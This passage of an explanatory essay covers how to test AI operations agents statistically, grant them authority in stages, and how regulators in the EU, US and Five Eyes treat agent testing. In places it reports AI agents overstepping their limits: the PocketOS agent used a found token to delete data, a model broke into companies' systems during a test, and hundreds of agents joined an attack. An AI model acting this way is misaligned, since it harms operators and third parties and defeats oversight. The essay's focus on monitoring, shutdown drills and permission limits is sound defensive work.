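The fees don't cover the test servers or the engineers who build the incidents. If each run takes up to an hour, 100 test systems can complete 30,000 runs in under two weeks. A large company could afford that for an agent it plans to rely on.

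If one harmful action occurs, the company needs about 474 runs instead of 300 to put the limit at 1%. Rewording the agent's instructions and restarting the count from zero can produce a pass by luck. An agent with a true rate of harmful actions of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 clean runs, so a company that keeps rewording and restarting will pass about once in 20 attempts, even if none of the new wordings helps. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. It also keeps the measures separate, so that a high success rate can't hide a poor record on forbidden actions.

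Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, turn a clean record into a forecast. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer has no other information about it, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running as long again. At the hosting company, an agent with 300 clean runs has a 50% chance of taking a harmful action within the next 300 incidents, which is six days of work. After 30,000 clean runs, it has the same chance over the next 600 days. Good reasons to trust the agent would justify a better forecast, but they would have to come from something other than the test.

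### Where testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. To see one failure, testers would wait an average of over a million years if they ran one copy of the system, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

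Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. A flight controller may process ten inputs a second, but a system that receives one input a day can be tested to the same standard in about 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. An operator's agent also receives few inputs, since even the hosting company has only 50 incidents a day, but each test takes minutes or hours. The company can therefore test for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but not for one deleted database in 100 years. Testing for the lower rate would keep 100 test systems busy for about six years, and by then the model would no longer be in use.

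Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to their argument after 20 years and found that cheap simulation had made much longer tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test environment and the program that grades the results can be trusted. If the hosting company's grading program never checks the backups, a million clean runs are no evidence that the agent leaves them alone. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish, because the limit depends on the system and on what other evidence exists.

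### Why 3,000 trials may count as 97

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but runs of the same incident tend to end the same way. In Incident-Arena, for example, GPT-6 Astra always solved some tasks and never solved others.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task, which is 0 if the choice of task makes no difference and 1 if every run of a task has the same result. Incident-Arena has 3,000 runs over 20 tasks, or 150 per task. With an assumed correlation of 0.2, these carry as much information as about 97 independent runs (3,000 ÷ 30.8). If none of the 3,000 had contained a harmful action, the upper limit on the rate of harmful actions would be about 3%, rather than the 0.1% that 3,000 independent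 runs would give.

Repeating the 20 tasks more often would hardly help, because the effective number of independent runs could never exceed 20 ÷ 0.2, which is 100. The assumed correlation of 0.2 is fairly realistic. The published pass rates imply a correlation of about 0.18 across all ten models. For Astra alone they imply about 0.5, which would limit the 20 tasks to the equivalent of about 40 independent runs. These correlations describe whether repairs passed, and the correlation for harmful actions may differ.

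The hosting company therefore needs many different incidents more than many runs. With five runs of each incident and a correlation of 0.2 between those runs, it would take 10,800 incidents and 54,000 runs to match 30,000 independent runs. The model fees would rise to about $177,000, but inventing 10,800 incidents would be much harder than paying them. A program can generate variants of an incident by changing the names of services or the size of the connection pool, but an agent that mishandles one variant will probably mishandle the others.

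The test incidents also have to resemble the ones the agent will face. Littlewood and Strigini insist that test cases be statistically representative of real use, and warn that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. If a fifth of the company's incidents start at payment providers and none of the test incidents do, the result doesn't apply to that fifth. But if the company lets its agent repair only connection pools, it needs to test only variations of that fault, which takes much less work.

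### Mistakes of very different sizes

Two harmful actions a year might be two unnecessary restarts or two deleted databases. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, and Rabanser and colleagues both use the classical measure of risk:

risk = chance of a violation × average severity of a violation

Pan and colleagues warn that most of an agent's failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so an average over a small sample will usually miss the catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. However, they weight low-, medium- and high-severity violations at 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. For the shop, an unnecessary restart might cost $100 and losing the order database $400,000, which is 4,000 times as much.

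The hosting company should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of harm. It might accept an unnecessary restart in 1% of incidents, which takes 300 independent runs to test, and an extra hour of downtime in 0.1%, which takes 3,000. Testing can't show that the agent will never delete a database, so the company should remove the agent's permission to do so and keep backups that the agent can't reach.

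### When every copy makes the same mistake

If a company adds a second agent to review the first one's repairs, the benefit depends on whether both agents miss the same bad repairs. If each misses 5% of them, the two together miss 0.25% when their failures are independent, but still 5% when the second overlooks exactly what the first does.

When several teams write the same program, their versions can fail on the same inputs, which reduces the safety engineers once hoped to gain by having the versions vote. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even people who never spoke to each other get them wrong.

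Two copies of one model have much more in common than two teams of programmers. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents using the same model often failed together. A second Claude would probably have approved the extra servers that the first wanted when Anthropic's cache broke. Using a model from another company as the reviewer may help, since models in Incident-Arena often failed on different tasks. But on one of the 20 tasks, nine of the ten models failed every trial and the tenth passed twice.

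Shared mistakes can also cause harm at many companies at once. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model and each expects two harmful actions a year. If widely used software changes its log format and the model misreads it, many of those 2,000 actions could happen on the same afternoon. A company's own tests would not reveal this risk, because they measure only how often its own agent fails.

### What a change does to old results

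Evidence from a test applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. Pan and colleagues write that a company must document any change to these and retest whatever the change affects, because the earlier evidence may no longer be valid.

Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair to a program may introduce a new fault, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't is to run the program for a long time without a failure. They also show that reliability improves more slowly as testing and fixing continue. In one military control system, the total testing time after 40 fixes was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 fixes it was 70 times. The effects of a fix are harder to contain with an agent, because a new instruction such as "always check the connection pool first" is part of the model's input during every incident,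 including those that have nothing to do with connection pools.

Past success with other versions is only modest evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has worked n times out of n, and estimate the chance that it works again, for someone with no other information, as

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If the hosting company's last three models all proved safe, this gives 80% for the fourth.

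If the company changed something every week, repeating all 30,000 runs each time would cost about $5 million a year in fees. It is more practical to match the retest to the type of change. A new model could alter the agent's behaviour anywhere, so it requires the full set of incidents. After a change to one tool, the company can start with the incidents in which the agent uses that tool. When it grants a new permission, it should retry every forbidden operation and add incidents in which the new permission offers a tempting shortcut. The company also has to keep the provider from replacing the model unannounced, usually by requesting a fixed version.

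Small deteriorations take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate of harmful actions has risen from 1% to 2%, the company would need about 2,300 independent runs each of the old and new versions. A quick retest of 100 incidents can catch a serious fault but can't show that the new version is as safe as the old.

### Giving authority in stages

Test incidents never quite match real ones, so it makes sense to keep testing on the live system while the agent can do little damage. Rabanser and colleagues suggest requiring minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot into real use, and higher levels as it gains autonomy. Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's duties as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its access as if it were an untrusted program.

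The table shows how this applies to the connection-pool incident at the hosting company. The numbers are examples, and a company that tolerates fewer mistakes would choose stricter ones.

| Stage | The agent's part in the incident | Before it may start | What stops it | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records that it would set the pool back to 40. Nobody reads this until the incident is over. | 300 different test incidents without a harmful action. Every forbidden operation fails when engineers try it with the agent's credentials. | It attempts to change anything | Withdraw its access. There is nothing to undo. |
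| Read-only work | Shows the engineer the cause and the evidence | 300 live incidents in shadow mode without a harmful proposal | Two wrong diagnoses in a month prolong an outage | Hide its diagnoses and let engineers investigate alone |
| Proposals | Prepares the change from 4 to 40, in the file and on the servers | At least 80% of 300 diagnoses prove correct | An approved change does harm, or an approver accepts a deliberate mistake | Restore the saved settings |
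| Reversible actions on a small share of systems | Restores the last working value on one server, and on the others only if that one recovers | 3,000 proposals without a harmful one | Errors or database connections pass a fixed limit, or the agent attempts anything else | A program undoes the change and calls an engineer. The agent goes back to proposals. |
| Wider authority | Reverses faulty setting changes in every shop, still one server at a time | 300 live repairs that still hold a day later | Any loss of data, or a second harmful action within a year | Engineers halt all its changes, and it returns to the previous stage |

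In shadow mode, the engineer shouldn't see the agent's conclusions while she works, because she might adopt them, and the company would mistake her agreement for evidence that the agent was right. Shadow mode also has the same weakness as a recording, since the company can judge the agent's first proposal but not how it would have dealt with the results.

Read-only work carries some risk too, because a convincing wrong diagnosis can cost the engineer time. The agent at Kiro works at this stage.

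The fourth stage depends on a tool with built-in limits. The tool might accept only connection settings that the server has used before, up to a maximum of 40 connections. Without that maximum, a change to one server could exhaust the database that all the servers share. The company should also choose at random which incidents the agent handles. If engineers pick the easy ones, the agent's record will make it look more capable than it is.

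Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, ranging from extra logging to pausing the agent, asking a person, blocking the action or isolating the system. A program the agent can't alter has to enforce this, because an agent whose repair has just made things worse may still predict that it is about to succeed.

At 50 incidents a day, the company collects 300 shadow incidents in six days and, if each incident produces one proposal, 3,000 proposals in two months. Repairs accumulate more slowly. If ten incidents a day follow a faulty setting change and the agent may repair a tenth of them, it makes one repair a day and needs ten months to reach 300. The single online shop, with 100 incidents a year, would need three years just to complete shadow mode. Small companies will have to rely on their suppliers' tests and keep the possible damage low enough that they can accept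 weaker evidence.

### Whether human approval is enough

Until the fourth stage, an engineer must approve every change the agent proposes. TechTarget reports that vendors usually respond to doubts about agents' reliability in this way. Illsley, an analyst, objects that people slow everything down. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, but a rough calculation supports it. If each of the hosting company's 50 daily incidents requires three changes, engineers have 150 proposals a day to approve, which takes five hours at two minutes each.

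Better agents make the approver's job harder in one respect, because harmful proposals become rarer. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, the engineers will see a harmful one about every 67 days and approve nearly everything in between. Bainbridge's warning about operators who watch a display on which little happens applies to them too. The company can measure how often they miss bad proposals by occasionally inserting a deliberately wrong one, which a program blocks even if someone approves it. If the engineers catch all of the first 20, they could still be missing up to about 15% of such proposals, by the rule of three.

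Jonathan Lebert of Booz Allen argues in TechTarget that every action by an agent should be "bounded, observable, testable, reversible and governed". The case for limiting damage rather than relying on approvals is clearest in the expected loss:

yearly loss = harmful proposals × share that approvers miss × damage from each

If the agent makes 150 proposals a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, the company gets about 5.5 harmful proposals a year. As an extreme case, suppose each would delete a database at a cost of $400,000. If approvers catch half of them, the expected loss is $1.1 million a year. If the agent can't delete databases and its worst mistake is an hour of downtime at $6,000, the expected loss is $33,000 a year even with no approvers. To reduce the loss that much while the agent can still delete databases, approvers would have to catch 98.5% of the harmful proposals. To show that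 they do, the company would have to insert about 200 deliberate mistakes, and the approvers would have to catch them all.

Limits work only if someone sets them correctly, and the founder of PocketOS didn't know what his token could do. A reversible change can still have irreversible effects, since restoring an old setting doesn't bring back the customers who left during the outage. An agent can also do a lot of harm through actions that are each within the rules, such as restarting one server in every shop at once, so the company also needs to limit the total number of changes per hour. Pan and colleagues suggest a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions, because a sequence may depart from the agent's task even when each step looks ordinary.

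Human approval remains useful for actions that nobody can undo and that the company can't forbid, such as moving the order database to a new server. If these come up three times a week instead of 150 times a day, an engineer has time to examine each one. She should check the database and the backup herself instead of relying on the agent's description.

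## Who requires agents to be tested, and what do the rules leave out?

Most official texts on testing AI agents are voluntary guidance. The few binding rules apply to particular systems, such as safety equipment in a waterworks, or to the companies that develop the largest models. Neither kind of rule covers the hosting company with several hundred shops, so the company largely decides for itself whether to run 30,000 tests or none.

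### Advice from the cyber agencies

Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes, jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies sort the risks into five categories:

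- Privilege: the agent has more access than its task needs, as at PocketOS.
- Design and configuration: for example, a system checks the agent's permissions once at start-up and relies on that answer long after it is out of date.
- Behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. If its goal is to maximise uptime, it might switch off security updates because they require restarts.
- Structure: connected agents and tools pass errors on. One agent invents a result and the next accepts it as true.
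- Accountability: several agents each make part of a decision, and afterwards nobody can tell which of them caused the mistake.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to extend their autonomy in phases. They say a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. An online shop that followed this advice could let its agent sort alerts, but an engineer would have to approve a database restart. The agencies also write that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, which suggests that some organisations already use them for more than low-risk tasks.

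For testing, the agencies recommend a sandbox, attacks by the company's own testers, and trials with different tools and degrees of autonomy, both with and without other agents. One technique they list is best-of-N sampling, in which testers give the agent the same prompt N times and keep the best result. Like pass@k, this helps testers discover a dangerous ability but doesn't show how often repairs fail.

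The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that many evaluation methods are "still evolving". Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the tests only partly reproduce real conditions. The agencies say these gaps can make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. That seems right for attacks, because attackers adapt to whatever the tests covered, but too pessimistic for ordinary repairs, because a company can measure how often they fail. The agencies set no minimum number of runs or maximum failure rate, so each company has to decide when an agent is ready for the next phase.

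In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice and drew attention to live monitoring, logs and a means of halting agents.

### Agents in plants and power grids

Nine agencies from seven countries had already published advice on physical infrastructure in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They say predictive models are typically used in the layers close to the machinery, and language models on the business network, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for the plant. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

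The agencies recommend that operators start on equipment built for testing, where simple imitations allow quick repetition. They recommend moving next to more realistic systems outside production, including real hardware connected to a simulation, and only after that to the plant. A waterworks might start its agent on simulated pumps, then connect a real pump controller to simulated pipes. Virtual controllers speed up testing when physical effects don't matter, which isn't the case when an agent closes valves.

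CISA and its partners also want operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. Their worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, shows how hard it is to set these well. The fictional operator wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare", which a tester can't check without a number.

The agencies' document is voluntary, and they acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT and that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment.

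### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's explanatory text gives water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud data centres as examples. An agent that closes valves in a waterworks could well qualify, but the agent at PocketOS and one that repairs connection pools for online shops probably wouldn't.

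The main duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. It has to test the system before release, using measures and probability thresholds that it defined in advance to suit the system's purpose. The law doesn't say what those thresholds should be. For critical infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own compliance, without an independent body. Authorities can investigate later and order a correction or withdrawal, and violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

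A utility that buys a finished agent has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep its logs. But if the utility builds its own agent around a purchased model, or substantially modifies a high-risk system it has bought, it becomes the provider and has to do the testing. The Act imposes these duties only if the agent counts as a safety component.

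These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Since August 2025, EU rules have required developers of the most powerful general models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The EU says these rules already give regulators the tools they need. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far regulators' powers extend, now that Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, has disclosed that a model broke into real companies' systems during a test.

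### What the United States asks for

Federal agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order of September 2026 requires it. The new term doesn't imply more capable systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has therefore become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

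Some of the center's recent evaluation work concerns what models help people do. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft about evaluating uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what that person already knows (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The first benchmark from its partnership with the company Scale AI consists of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that has both useful and harmful applications, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Such tests matter for national security, but an operator can learn little from them about whether an agent will tamper with her database.

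Other NIST work deals more directly with AI in operation. A March report by NIST (2026) on monitoring AI after deployment drew on three workshops and a literature review, and recorded repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring. In October, NIST published ten principles for agents' identities and permissions. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, minimal and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. But Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that, according to NIST, current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle, and that a practical guide will follow.

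Also in October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of models. The practices are meant for frontier developers. Future phases may cover the training and evaluation of agentic AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The White House has relied on voluntary agreements. In August it completed a framework for testing how well advanced US models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the accord as a promise to "self-police", and it has no legal force.

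Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarks and a "trusted partner" status. According to a policy proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the status has no established criteria, so nobody can properly judge who is eligible. The proposal recommends that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards and that NIST publish criteria for partners.

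Developers have also made their own promises. In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework provides for safety cases once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. An operator could write one for its own agent, and would then have to explain why the agent cannot reach the backups, not just report that it passed 300 tests.

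Illinois will require audits from 2028. How much they help an operator will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who reads only a developer's safety procedures would not find a token in a customer's files.

Bank supervision comes closest to examining the operator. In the autumn of 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing how banks use AI, including agents. One of its sixteen components is testing, meant to provide evidence that the controls keep working. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. By its reasoning, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal texts. The framework guides examiners' judgment, so it doesn't prescribe a particular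 test.

### The part that only the operator can test

Before the accident at PocketOS, Anthropic could have tested whether its model uses credentials it finds by chance. But it couldn't have known that PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, or that Railway's API would delete a volume immediately, and only PocketOS and Railway could have tested for those conditions.

The Five Eyes guidance divides responsibility in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address their advice on evaluation and red teaming mainly to developers and vendors, and tell operators that they may want to consult it when choosing an agent. Their advice on phased deployment, monitoring and permissions is for both vendors and operators. They also say operators should run regular security tests once the agent is in use. This division makes sense because a developer can test a model once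 for thousands of customers. But a company could read it as permission to skip its own tests before the agent goes live, when a bad token is easiest to find.

Contracts can fill some of the gap. Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) says the security risk depends on the sensitivity of the agent's function, the scope of its permissions and how far the customer can restrict it. The law firm says companies buying software already negotiate security standards, incident reports, audit rights and liability. With agents, they also have to agree whether a harmful action counts as a security incident, a product defect or a known limitation of the technology. PocketOS and Railway argued about a similar question after the data was lost. A large bank can insist on such clauses, but a shop that signs up on a website usually accepts the terms offered.

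### Should the deployed agent have to pass a test?

One argument for a legal duty to test is that a company that skips the tests doesn't bear all of the damage. PocketOS's rental firms lost bookings, although they had no say in which agent it used or what that agent could access. The other argument is that only the company using the agent sees the whole system.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece, makes the second argument for defence and critical infrastructure. It calls for a stand-down drill before an agent gets any access, in which the organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. The drill has to include agents that work together, because roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. At the shop, the engineer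 might stop the agent at 02:20 and wait to see whether a database restart the agent had scheduled for 03:00 still happens. Telling the model to stop would not cancel the restart, so a test of the model alone would miss this problem.

Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats are "entirely inadequate". He was reacting to incidents at the AI companies, so his criticism supports more regulation in general rather than this particular duty.

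One argument against requiring tests is that a test that delays an agent also delays its benefits. The OCC says banks with adequate controls stand to gain from agents in ways including faster service, better fraud detection and lower costs. President Trump has said he will never "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in September, though he was talking about AI as a whole.

The cost of a testing duty depends on how often companies must repeat the test. Suppose the law made the single online shop complete 300 clean runs after every change to its agent, and the shop changed something every week. At $3.28 a run, the model fees alone would be about $51,000 a year. If ten of the shop's 100 yearly incidents are outages, and the agent saves $4,000 in each, it saves $40,000 a year, so the shop would be better off without the agent. If the law required only one full test a year, the fees would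 be about $1,000, and the agent would still be worth having if the supplier provided the test incidents.

The other objection is that companies would learn to pass the inspection instead of making their agents safer. Tyagi and Chandola (2026), in *The new rules of cybersecurity*, describe how a researcher found weak cryptographic keys at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues digital certificates, despite independent audits. They write about cybersecurity generally and want regulators to put more weight on coping with attacks, since periodic audits may no longer be enough. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the audits did find, so the example doesn't show that audits are useless.

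If a testing rule required only 300 clean runs, a company could satisfy it by running one easy incident 300 times. With the correlation of 0.2 assumed earlier, those runs would provide about as much evidence as five independent runs. A regulator could require varied incidents, or keep some of them secret, but someone would have to invent them and replace any that became known.

Both objections are weaker against a narrower duty. A law could require operators to try every forbidden operation with the agent's own credentials, restore a backup and run a stand-down drill. These checks cost little, give a clear result and address mistakes that no affordable number of test runs can rule out. Following the OCC's principle, the law could limit the duty to agents that can destroy data or move physical equipment, and exempt those that only read logs.

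The table compares the main instruments as they stood in late 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What they should test | Who checks | When it applies | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Developers, vendors and operators (voluntary) | The agent in a sandbox, then in phases with growing access | The companies themselves, with regular outside reviews | Since May 2026 | The operator reduces the agent's access and autonomy |
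| Guidance on operational technology | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure (voluntary) | The AI system on test equipment, then on realistic systems outside production | The operator, with its vendors | Since December 2025 | The plant returns to conventional automation or manual control |
| EU AI Act, safety components in critical infrastructure | Mainly the system's provider (binding) | The whole AI system, against thresholds set in advance | The provider, and authorities afterwards | From 2 December 2027 | Correction, withdrawal or fines |
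| EU AI Act, most powerful models | The model's developer (binding) | The model, including adversarial tests | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | Since August 2025 | Correction or fines |
| OCC framework | Bank examiners, and through them the banks | The controls on a bank's AI systems and agents | Bank examiners | Since autumn 2026 | Ordinary bank supervision |
| White House accord | Six US technology companies (voluntary) | The companies' internal controls | An external auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal penalty |
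| Pledges on outside evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI (voluntary) | The developers' own models and safeguards | Evaluators working inside the companies | Announced September 2026 | No legal penalty |
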